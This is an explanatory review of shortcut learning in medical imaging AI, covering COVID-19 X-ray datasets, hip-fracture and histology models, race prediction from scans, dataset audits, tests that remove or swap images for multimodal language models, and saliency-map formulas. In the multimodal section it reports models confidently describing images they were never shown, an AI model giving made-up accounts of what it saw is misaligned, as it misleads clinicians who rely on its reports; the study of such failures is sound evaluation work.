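However, the experiment doesn't show whether the original networks used the text. The team trained new networks on the masked images, and a network that can't see text may learn to use another cue. The result therefore proves only that the text was unnecessary. In their audit, DeGrave and colleagues found that swapping text did affect their models. Both findings can be true if a dataset contains several cues and networks use whichever are available.

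Dhont and colleagues also settled on pixel intensity by elimination. They had already evened out the brightness and contrast of every image, so any remaining difference must have been subtler, and it could have involved sharpness, file compression or the shape of the lungs. They don't report testing whether changing an image's intensity changed the model's prediction, or repeating the class swap with masked images. They did establish that something inside the lung area was enough to produce the inflated scores. Tartaglione and colleagues had found much the same in Turin.

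### Auditing the datasets and the papers

Other teams examined the datasets instead of testing networks. In August 2020, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues traced the history of each public collection and drew a diagram of which ones contained parts of others. They too warned against taking the two classes from separate datasets, but they also found problems within single sources. In two Spanish collections, COVID-19 was significantly more common in the front-to-back X-rays typical of bedridden patients. Taking both classes from the same hospitals therefore prevents a model from using the source as a shortcut, but the model could still use the type of X-ray.

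*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) was the widest review of the published models. Its team of clinicians and algorithm developers searched for papers on X-ray and CT models from January to early October 2020. They found 2,212, removed irrelevant and poorly documented ones, and examined 61 in detail. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

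Sixteen of the 61 papers used X-rays of the Guangzhou children for comparison, and often did not mention the patients' ages. External tests could have exposed some of the problems, but 47 papers reported only internal ones. One of the 13 papers that claimed an external test used a dataset that contained its training images. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for datasets like this one, which developers assemble from other datasets and redistribute under a new name.

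The reviewers found these faults by reading papers, so they could cover far more models than anyone could have rebuilt. But reading can't show that a particular model used a shortcut. Roberts and colleagues write that a model trained on infected adults and young children "is merely detecting children vs. adults". That is very likely, but confirming it for a given model would require testing that model on healthy adults or infected children.

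As a simple check of this kind, they recommend running the model on X-rays taken before the pandemic, when every positive result must be a false alarm. They also recommend saliency maps, but the results from Dhont and colleagues give reason to treat these maps with caution.

The Guangzhou X-rays of children remained in use. Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, collected 46 papers that reported high accuracies, and their table of sources links 20 of them to the Guangzhou set. These researchers had learned about the problem when an earlier model of theirs, which had scored well in development, gave unsatisfactory results in tests at a hospital in Colombia. They traced the bias to the imaging device.

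*Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 overview, still warns about poorly documented "remix" datasets and classes taken from different sources. *Toward Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Disease Classification* (2026) still uses Cohen's collection. It takes both of its classes from there, 478 images of COVID-19 and 190 of other kinds of pneumonia, and acknowledges that they come from scattered case reports. Using a single collection avoids comparing one collection with another, but it may not be enough to prevent shortcuts. Tartaglione and colleagues had also trained a network on infected and uninfected patients from Cohen's collection alone. It classified all 15 of its internal test images correctly but reached an AUC of only 0.61 on images from Turin.

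## How are shortcuts found when no one can see the cue?

Dhont and colleagues' heat maps helped little with a cue spread through the whole image, and people can't see such a cue in the X-rays either. Researchers have found cues like this with attribute prediction, which means trying to predict facts that hospitals record about each patient and scan, such as the make of the machine. A separate test is then needed to show whether the diagnosis depends on these cues.

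### Twenty facts from a hip X-ray

Badgeley and Zech already knew from working together on the pneumonia study that a network could recognise a hospital. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), they and their colleagues used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai to train models to predict 20 variables: whether the hip was fractured, five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 details of hospital procedure. The models predicted all 20 better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture.

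The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve on that. Doctors handle patients with a suspected fracture differently from patients who just have a sore hip, so the records partly reflect what the doctors already suspected.

To test whether the fracture model was using such information, the team kept all 207 X-rays with fractures in the test set and changed the comparison group, choosing patients without fractures who increasingly resembled those with fractures. Once the two groups have the same ages, symptoms and scanners, a model can't use those factors to tell them apart, but one that detects broken bones should still do well. The counts in the table come from the preprint of the same title by Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018).

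| Comparison patients, without fractures | AUC | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.77 | 49 of 209 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 68 of 198 |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 | 95 of 209 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital variables | 0.52 | 128 of 204 |

The model flagged about three quarters of the fractures in every row, but it flagged more and more of the healthy hips, until it did no better than guessing. This shows that the model relied on a shortcut, but not which cue it used. Even the individual steps are hard to interpret, because matching on symptoms also happened to equalise the fracture rates on the two most common scanners.

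Matching on age and sex left the AUC almost unchanged (second row), so a team that knew only patients' age and sex would have seen no problem. This matters for anyone using public data because, according to the preprint, the largest public X-ray collections did not include scanner settings or hospital procedures at the time.

The model's design probably made the result more extreme. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, and reduced the network's 2,048 features to the ten combinations that varied most between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A thin crack in a bone may have hardly affected them. The team chose this simple design to compare many models quickly, and they acknowledge that it loses detail.

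They ran the same test on an Australian hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied, which had an AUC of 0.994. It scored 0.99 with and without matching. The model zoomed in on the hip joint before examining it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which may have kept the fracture visible and cut out cues at the edges. But its images all came from emergency patients, and the Australian records had fewer variables to match on, so the comparison can't show that zooming kept the score steady.

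Later accounts have misreported the study. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, lists "scanner identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy" among the documented cases. The perfect score was for predicting the scanner from the image, and nothing in the study predicted fractures perfectly.

### The hospital in the tissue stain

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue, stained purple and pink. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that many hospitals contributed to. Geneticists already knew that the collection's genetic data varied with the laboratory that had processed it, so the team had good reason to look for the same problem in the images.

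Networks trained to identify which hospital had contributed a slide reached average AUCs between 0.964 and 0.998 across six types of cancer. A model that had only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the networks' performance. Part of the cue is visible, since some hospitals' slides are more purple and others more pink. But evening out the colours with standard methods still left the average AUC for each cancer above 0.85. Differences in texture remained, and scanners and file compression may also have contributed.

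Howard and colleagues then measured how much other predictions depended on which hospital a slide came from. Researchers with a limited collection of slides usually divide it into three parts, train a model on two, test it on the third, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Slides from one hospital normally end up in all three parts. The team compared this method with a version that kept all of a hospital's slides in the same part, so the model was never tested on slides from a hospital it had trained on.

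| Predicted from the slide | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, bowel cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous tumour type, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The models could predict 56 features when slides from the same hospital appeared in both the training and test sets. When each hospital's slides were kept in only one set, the models could no longer predict 20 of those features. Features that pathologists can see, such as how abnormal the cells look, mostly remained predictable. A hospital shortcut would produce this pattern, but unfamiliar slides can lower a score for other reasons, and a real biological link found at only one hospital would also disappear.

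The direction of the errors also suggests a shortcut. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides whose patients were mostly of African ancestry. Models trained with the hospitals mixed were more likely to wrongly assign African ancestry to Chicago's patients of European ancestry, as expected if the models had learned to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry. The test covered 2,206 small pieces of slides, but only three of the 20 patients had European ancestry, so it is weak evidence for a general claim.

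*Biased data, biased AI* (2023) compared two networks of identical structure on the same collection. Features from the network trained on everyday objects identified the hospital with 70% accuracy, while features from the one trained to classify cancers did so with more than 86%. The second network may have been using the hospital to recognise the cancer, or it may have described tissue in more detail, and the accuracy figures aren't enough to tell which.

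### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose labels that a knee X-ray should not reveal. They trained networks to predict whether patients in a large arthritis study avoided beer or refried beans, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

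The team attributed the scores to differences in equipment and to markers of the clinical site. In related work, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found evidence that such cues were available. Their paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, reports predicting the clinical centre from knee X-rays with more than 95% accuracy. Recognising the centre helps a network predict who eats beans if people near one centre eat more of them than people near another. The networks could also learn the year of the X-ray. Attempts to remove these cues had little success, and Hill said that a network prevented from learning one "will instead learn another it previously ignored".

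*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls the saliency maps that accompanied these predictions spurious and says the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. "Impossible" is too strong, because sex, age and weight all affect how a knee looks and probably also affect who drinks beer, so some of the signal may have come from the patient's body. That signal would still not be evidence that beer changes the knee. The experiment is most valuable as a warning about how to interpret the size of a result, since an AUC of 0.73 would look like a modest discovery if the label had been a plausible disease.

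### Race, and the failure to locate it

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. But earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models made different errors for different racial groups, possibly because the models could recognise race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could do this, using patients' self-reported race.

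The networks recognised Black patients from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on internal tests and 0.96 to 0.98 on external ones. Networks also identified race from chest CT scans (0.96 internally, 0.87 and 0.90 externally), neck X-rays (0.92) and mammograms (0.81). *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) later compared a general-purpose X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays, and reported that the model's features could be used to predict age, sex and race more accurately than the radiologists did.

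Gichoya and colleagues first checked whether ordinary factors could explain how the models predicted race. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build combined reached 0.65. Because bone density differs on average between Black and White patients, the team also clipped the brightest pixels, where bone shows up, but the image model's AUC stayed at about 0.95. But a network trained on data in which disease was equally distributed reached only 0.75. This could be because such balancing usually requires a smaller training set, or because disease played some role.

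Next they degraded the images to see when the signal would vanish. A low-pass filter removes fine detail and leaves a blur, while a high-pass filter leaves only edges and texture. Networks could still identify the patient's race after a good deal of either, even when high-pass filtering was so strong that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the picture was an X-ray.

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC for race |
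|---|---|
| Reduced to 160 by 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| Noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 |
| Areas highlighted by saliency maps covered | 0.67 or higher |

They also divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was enough for almost the full score. Images of the lungs alone and images of everything except the lungs both worked, though less well than the whole X-ray. The team concluded that no single region or level of detail was responsible.

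That is a fair reading of the nine squares, but the table shows that the network lost much of its performance when the highlighted areas were covered. The saliency maps had therefore marked something relevant, even if enough remained elsewhere for the network to beat guessing. When a signal is repeated all over an image, removing one copy at a time can't reveal what the copies have in common.

Models might read race partly from the way technicians take the image. Gichoya and colleagues argue against this because race remained readable when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. But technicians can adjust a machine's settings for each patient, so using one type of equipment doesn't keep the settings constant. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reported a different result for heart ultrasound. Networks could read age and sex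 from the videos at several institutions, but they read race less accurately and did worse at new institutions. The paper's experiments suggested that the networks inferred race by predicting known confounders that differ between racial groups.

### Readable but unused

Gichoya and colleagues found that race could be predicted from medical images, and from the features of networks trained to detect disease. They also wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" when they produce different outcomes for different races, but their experiments don't show that the disease-detection networks used this information.

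Glocker and colleagues explain how a network can carry information about race without using it. The last layer of a network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the disease score is *x*₁ + *x*₂, while race depends on *x*₁ − *x*₂. A patient with the values 3 and 1 and another with 1 and 3 both get a disease score of 4, but their differences are 2 and −2. Anyone who computes the difference can identify race perfectly, although the difference has no effect on the disease score. If race depended on the sum instead, a higher disease score would go with one race. The network can also encode race and disease in entirely separate features.

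One test freezes all but the last layer of a disease network, then retrains that layer to predict race. The retrained layer can do this whether race follows the difference or the sum, because retraining discards the layer's old weights, which determine what the diagnosis uses. Glocker and colleagues therefore conclude that this test is not enough on its own.

They combined it with three other checks on two large collections of chest X-rays. One check corrected for differences between the groups in the test set. In CheXpert, Black patients were five to eight years younger on average than Asian and White patients, and 33% of their X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 41% for White patients. Those differences alone could cause a model's error rates to differ between the groups. The team drew new, balanced test sets from the same images, and part of the gap in error rates disappeared.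 They also trained networks to predict disease and patient characteristics together, and inspected how the features were arranged. These checks can show whether the directions for race and disease overlap, but they don't remove information about race from the network.

### Changing how much a model knows

Brown and colleagues went further and varied how strongly a model's features encode an attribute such as age. In their method, called shortcut testing, a network has one output for the disease and another for the attribute, both computed from the same features. A setting controls how the age output shapes those features during training. Positive values reward features that reveal age, and negative values penalise them. The team trained five models at each of 25 values, or 125 in all.

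They then froze each model and measured how well a new layer could predict age from the model's features. The average error could range from about 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for guessing the average age every time. They also measured how much each model's rates of correct and false alarms changed with the patient's age. If the models whose features predicted age better also had rates that varied more with age, the team took this as a sign of a shortcut.

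The correlations below run from −1 to 1. A positive value means that models with more readable information about the attribute had more uneven error rates.

| Diagnosis and training data | Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 0.22 |
| Effusion, ages made more different | Age | 0.67 |
| Effusion, ages matched | Age | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 |
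| Acne | Age | 0.18 (not significant) |

The effusion results are a good check on the method, because the team had controlled how useful age would be, and the correlation rose and fell with it. The result for enlarged hearts comes closest to answering the objection to the work on race. In that dataset, models whose features revealed more about race treated Black and White patients less evenly. Some of the fairer models were just as accurate overall, so the information about race added little to accuracy.

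Brown and colleagues presented acne as a case where the models encoded age but didn't seem to use it as a shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other skin patients, the models encoded age strongly, and their performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Reducing how strongly the models encoded age had no significant effect on this difference, so Brown and colleagues looked for another cause. Their conclusion is less certain than it appears, because the correlation of 0.18 for acne is close to the 0.22 for effusion in the original data, which they counted as a shortcut. Only the effusion correlation was statistically significant by the usual threshold.

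The method also has practical limits. Someone has to name the attribute, and the records have to contain it. The method tests a way of building a classifier by training 125 models, so a hospital can't apply it to a finished product. Suppressing age may also damage features that the model needs to detect the disease. With the original effusion data, models that encoded less information about age were slightly fairer but less accurate. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* avoids altering the features by comparing heat maps for the disease with heat maps for the attribute.

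### Networks that recognise the camera

Many medical models now start from an image encoder, a general-purpose network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The hip-fracture model's encoder separated images by scanner before it had been trained on any X-rays. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated the source of this sensitivity using everyday photographs, whose files often record the camera model, the exposure and how strongly software compressed the picture.

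The researchers tested separately whether an encoder's features contain information about the camera or compression, and whether that information affects how the encoder identifies objects. For the first test, they trained a simple classifier to predict the camera or the compression from the features. For the second, they had the encoder identify the object in a test picture by finding the most similar pictures in a labelled set. They compressed the labelled pictures of the correct object in the same way as the test picture and all the others differently, then reversed the arrangement. An encoder that ignored compression would do equally well both times, but the ones they tested did not.

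Researchers traced the cause by controlling the training data. They defined 22 compression settings, assigned one to each type of object, and varied how often the pictures followed that assignment. When compression was unrelated to the object, the trained network could barely detect it. As the link grew stronger, the network detected compression more easily, and compression interfered more with recognising objects. The network also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, neither of which the researchers had linked to anything.

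A second experiment, on captioned photographs, shows why both measurements are needed. The team trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million pictures in which camera settings were weakly, moderately or strongly linked to the subject. The networks' ability to predict the settings followed no clear pattern, but the settings consistently interfered most with recognition in the strongly linked set, and measuring prediction alone would have missed much of that difference.

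The remedies worked better than the knee study would suggest. Randomly blurring pictures, changing their colours and turning some grey during training made networks less sensitive to compression and cameras. A layer trained to hide compression also hid other traces, whereas Hill had found that a network deprived of one cue used another. Compression and resizing may leave similar fine traces that a single correction can remove, while the site and year of a knee X-ray could show up in many unrelated ways. Stojnić and colleagues did not test medical images, so it is unclear which pattern a hospital should expect.

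## What can a test on new or altered images prove?

An external test changes the scanners, patients and labelling rules all at once, and any of these changes can raise or lower a model's AUC.

### When the labels differ

Two collections can label the same kind of X-ray differently. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes how the makers of the large public collections labeled them. Stanford's software for CheXpert, unlike the NIH's, could assign the label "uncertain", so each developer has to decide whether such an image counts as diseased. For PadChest, radiologists assigned about 27% of the labels by hand and a neural network assigned the rest.

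If a second hospital also labels doubtful cases as pneumonia, a model's AUC can fall there even though it detects pneumonia as well as before. Wrong labels may similarly have lowered the score for collapsed lungs without a drain.

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argued in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that chest X-ray models do badly on images from other collections because of the labels, not the images. They trained models on several public collections and tested each model on the others. Predictions transferred best for enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs. Models trained on other collections predicted pneumonia poorly on the NIH images but well on the rest. The worst result was for "infiltration", a loose term for a cloudy patch of lung, where performance was inverted between PadChest and the NIH collection. The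 team reasoned that if differences in the images were the only problem, it would be odd for more than half of the diagnoses to transfer well while the others varied so much.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because an enlarged heart is also easier to see than pneumonia. Zech had suggested that models rely more on other cues when the disease is hard to see, so shortcuts could produce much the same pattern. Relabelled images give better evidence because the pictures stay the same. When other teams relabelled NIH X-rays, their pneumonia labels matched the originals with an F1 score as low as 10%, where 100% is full agreement, so a model that reproduced one set of labels perfectly would score very badly on the other. Cohen and colleagues also found that models trained on different collections could agree closely with each other and still score badly, as you would expect if the test labels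 were wrong.

They advise against retraining a model on the local hospital's data as a remedy. Their model trained on all the collections beat nearly all the others, but they attribute this to its training data including images from the same source as each test. Retraining may only teach a model local labelling habits.

### When the patients differ

A change in disease prevalence does not by itself alter the AUC, but it can greatly change other measures, such as the share of a model's alarms that are correct. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* lists six X-ray collections, in which the share of images showing a collapsed lung ranges from 0.3% in PadChest to 28.4% in SIIM. If a model had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on both, 78% of its alarms would be correct on SIIM and fewer than 3% on PadChest. A team that tracked only this measure might suspect a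 shortcut where none existed.

The kinds of patients in a test can also change the AUC. *Generalizability of deep learning models for dental image analysis* tested a model for lesions at the tips of tooth roots on X-rays from two centres, and found that its performance was associated with patients' root-canal fillings and restorations. This could reflect a simple difference in patients. But dentists place root-canal fillings in diseased teeth, so the model could also be using fillings as a shortcut, much as a model can use chest drains. The association doesn't show which explanation is right, and the fall in the pneumonia model's score at Indiana was similarly ambiguous.

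### A steady score with uneven errors

A shortcut based on chest drains can still work at a new hospital. Shortcuts based on patient characteristics are more awkward, because the overall score can stay the same while the errors shift from one group of patients to another.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* trained 3,456 models to detect four findings, using six training methods and images from Boston in the MIMIC-CXR collection, and tested them on five other collections. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere. Fairness, measured as the gap in error rates between groups of patients, was much less predictable. Of 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic, five had a negative correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere, and three had only a weak positive one. The correlation was 0.98 for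 fluid around the lungs and age. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

A model trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no abnormal findings wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate on Stanford images. On Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. This doesn't prove that the model used sex as a shortcut. The study chose thresholds separately for each dataset, using a rule that depends on the share of images labelled "no finding", which was 10% at Stanford and about 40% in Boston. That could have contributed to the larger rise for women, as could differences in illness or labelling between men and women.

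Models whose features revealed more about a patient characteristic generally had larger gaps in Boston, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the reported examples. When the researchers chose a model using only Boston data, picking one whose features revealed little about the characteristic led to smaller gaps at new sites than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This result is more suggestive, because one would expect it if some models relied on links between patient characteristics and disease that held only in Boston. However, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so the researchers could not use the other collections to test any effect involving it.

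### Predicting the fall without a second hospital

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to estimate the external score from a single hospital's data. They shuffle the pixels of every image at random, which destroys all shapes and leaves only the histogram, the count of pixels at each level of brightness. Then they train a new model on the shuffled images and test it on other shuffled images. No doctor could diagnose anything from such a picture, so they attribute any score above 0.5 mainly to the way hospitals acquire images. They subtract this excess from the ordinary model's internal score:

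estimated external AUC = internal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5.

The table gives six of their eleven comparisons. Rounding explains differences of 0.01 between the formula and the estimates.

| Trained on | Tested on | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
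| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Diagnostic lung CT | Lung CT for planning radiotherapy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | Another hospital's recordings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The COVID-19 result fits the conclusion Dhont and colleagues had reached by elimination, that overall pixel intensity was enough to identify an image's source. A network given only the brightness counts reached 0.80.

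Ong Ly and colleagues report that the estimates came within 4% of the external score on average, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average. The average size of the errors was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the internal scores. Every estimate for images was within 0.06 of the external score, while the ECG estimate was off by 0.18. But in three of the six comparisons between ordinary chest X-ray collections, the uncorrected internal score predicted the external score at least as well as the estimate did.

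The formula also assumes that the model uses whatever the shuffled images reveal. In the invented Hospital A example, the marker alone gave an AUC of 0.90 and the genuine sign of disease gave 0.70. Suppose the shuffled images revealed only the marker. For the model that used both cues, the formula would predict an AUC of 0.94 − 0.90 + 0.5 = 0.54 at Hospital B, close to the true 0.60. For a model that did not use the marker, it would predict 0.70 − 0.90 + 0.5 = 0.30, but the true AUC would be 0.70. The shuffled model, like the networks trained on skin photographs without the lesion, shows only what information was available.

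Some of that information may be medical. Obesity, for instance, raises the risk of an enlarged heart and may also change the brightness of an X-ray. To check, the team tested the shuffled models on shuffled images from the second hospital. The models averaged 0.52, so most of what they had learned was specific to the first hospital. The ECG model reached 0.60, however, which may explain part of its large error. Shuffling can also cause the opposite problem. It erases cues that don't change the histogram, such as a marker's position in the frame, along with the anatomy, so the estimate comes out too high.

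### Taking the image away from a language model

Multimodal language models answer written questions about pictures, so an experimenter can try a cruder alteration, removing the picture to see whether the model still answers correctly. Gu, Fu and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), using multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. They also picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. Guessing among the five options would give an accuracy of 20% on these questions.

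| Model | NEJM: with / without image | JAMA: with / without image | Image-dependent questions: with / without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

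GPT-4o's 3.4% is the most sensible result in the last column, because it usually refused to answer. The answer options helped the other models. When the team replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, the rate for guessing, while its score with the image rose to 91%.

The team also swapped the image in 40 questions for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But if they counted the newly correct option as the right answer, as their description implies, the models chose the option that matched the new image about half the time. A model that ignored images could not have done that.

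*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) extended the removal test to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On six sets of questions, three of them medical, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. Without any X-rays, it beat the leading multimodal models on unseen questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Models often described the missing images confidently and in detail, so asking a model what it saw is a poor way to look for shortcuts.

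The team then discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's score dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%. This drop exaggerates the problem. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the remaining questions must include some that are hard or whose wording misleads the model. Asadi and colleagues warn against reading these scores as absolute, and say they don't claim that models never use images.

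Other results show that models do use images. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 2,579 questions in Japanese licensing exams. The drop in commercial models' scores ranged from 5.7 percentage points on the physicians' exam to 39.8 on the public health nurses' exam, where nearly all the images were charts, tables or similar material that the question did not describe. In the online consultations of *MedRealMM* (2026), images raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points. Newer models can also do tasks that can't be solved from text alone. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) asked models whether medical images lined up correctly, and GPT-6 Astra performed strongly throughout. In one set-up, Claude Fable 5.1 identified 84.6% of the misaligned cases and 98.1% of the aligned ones.

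### Is answering without the image an imaging shortcut?

Correct answers to exam questions with the image removed are mostly not evidence of a shortcut in how a model reads images. A telltale set of answer options is a shortcut, but it is in the exam's text and would not exist in a clinic. A patient's history is not a shortcut, since doctors use it too. A correct answer without the image also doesn't show what the model does when it has the image. The removal tests mainly expose a weakness in the benchmarks, whose scores developers had taken as evidence that models could read medical images.

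Removing the image can even mislead researchers about how a model uses it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight openly available systems yes-or-no questions about X-rays. When they replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, three systems that normally used the image answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. These systems therefore kept every correct "no", which made up between 25% and 41% of their correct answers, regardless of how they had reached those answers with the real X-rays.

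Swapping in another patient's X-ray works better. Four systems changed 48–60% of their correct answers when the new patient differed on the finding being asked about, but only 18–26% when the new patient matched. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to everything. The four systems were therefore responding to something in the image that goes with the finding, but the swap changes the whole image, so a system that responds to a chest drain would pass as easily as one that responds to a collapsed lung.

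Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area where radiologists had marked the finding. This changed only 6–34% of the four systems' correct answers. Two radiologists who judged a sample of the same masked images changed 38% and 13% of theirs. Signs of disease often extend beyond the marked area, so a system that gives the same answer after masking doesn't necessarily rely on a shortcut.

### Which stages these tests complete

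An ordinary external test can raise suspicion that a model uses a shortcut, but it cannot demonstrate one. If the shortcut also works on the external images, the test may not even raise suspicion. To demonstrate a shortcut, researchers have to control what differs between the test sets, as in the class-swap test on COVID-19 models. Shuffled or covered images can demonstrate a shortcut only if researchers test the original model on them and its answers depend on what remains in the images.

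Researchers can't identify the cue from any of these tests, because a score doesn't show what in the image produced it. They have to identify the cue before they can change it alone to confirm the shortcut.

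## Can saliency maps reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

In controlled experiments, saliency maps have mostly failed to reveal shortcuts to people who didn't know what to look for, and they work badly when the cue is spread through the whole image. Some maps do highlight a visible cue well when researchers have planted it and know where it is. Saliency maps are still appealing when an external test has only hinted at a shortcut, because making one doesn't require data from a second hospital or a theory about the cue.

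### How the maps are calculated

Write *F*(*x*) for the model's score for an image *x*, and *x*ᵢ for the brightness of pixel *i*. The simplest map is the input gradient:

*M*ᵢ = |∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ|

The gradient measures how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker, not how much the pixel contributed. Suppose a score equals the brightness of a marker up to 1, then stays at 1. If the marker's brightness is 2, a small change in brightness doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero. Yet removing the marker would lower the score from 1 to 0.

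Integrated gradients avoid this problem. The method starts from a baseline image *b*, often all black, turns it gradually into the real image, and averages the gradient along the way:

*M*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the marker example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the marker gets 2 × ½ = 1, the whole score. But a black pixel matches the black baseline, so *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ is zero and the pixel gets no credit, however much the model relies on it. If a model used a black border or a dark corner as a shortcut, this map could not show it.

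A class activation map works with regions instead of pixels. Many image networks turn the picture into a stack of coarse grids, each recording where one learned pattern appears. Let *A*ₖ(*u*,*v*) be the strength of pattern *k* in grid cell (*u*,*v*). The network averages each grid, multiplies the average by a weight *w*ₖ, and adds up the results to get the score. Doing the same sum for each cell separately gives the map:

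*M*(*u*,*v*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*u*,*v*)

The map shows how much each cell added to the score, but only coarsely. In a 7-by-7 grid, one cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a typical 224-by-224 image, and the cell's value also depends on pixels outside that area. Grad-CAM, the most common variant, works on more kinds of network because it calculates the weights from gradients.

### A location is not a cue

All three formulas give one number per pixel or region, so they can show where the score came from but not which feature there produced it. A highlighted marker might matter for its shape, brightness or position. A highlighted lung might contain signs of disease, a chest drain, or traces of the hospital's image processing.

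Contrast, texture and colour balance are harder still, because they have no location. Suppose a model's score is simply the image's average brightness. Each of the *n* pixels then has a gradient of 1/*n*, and the map is a uniform grey. If the score is the contrast, measured as the variance of the pixels around their mean *m*, the gradient is

∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ = 2(*x*ᵢ − *m*)/*n*

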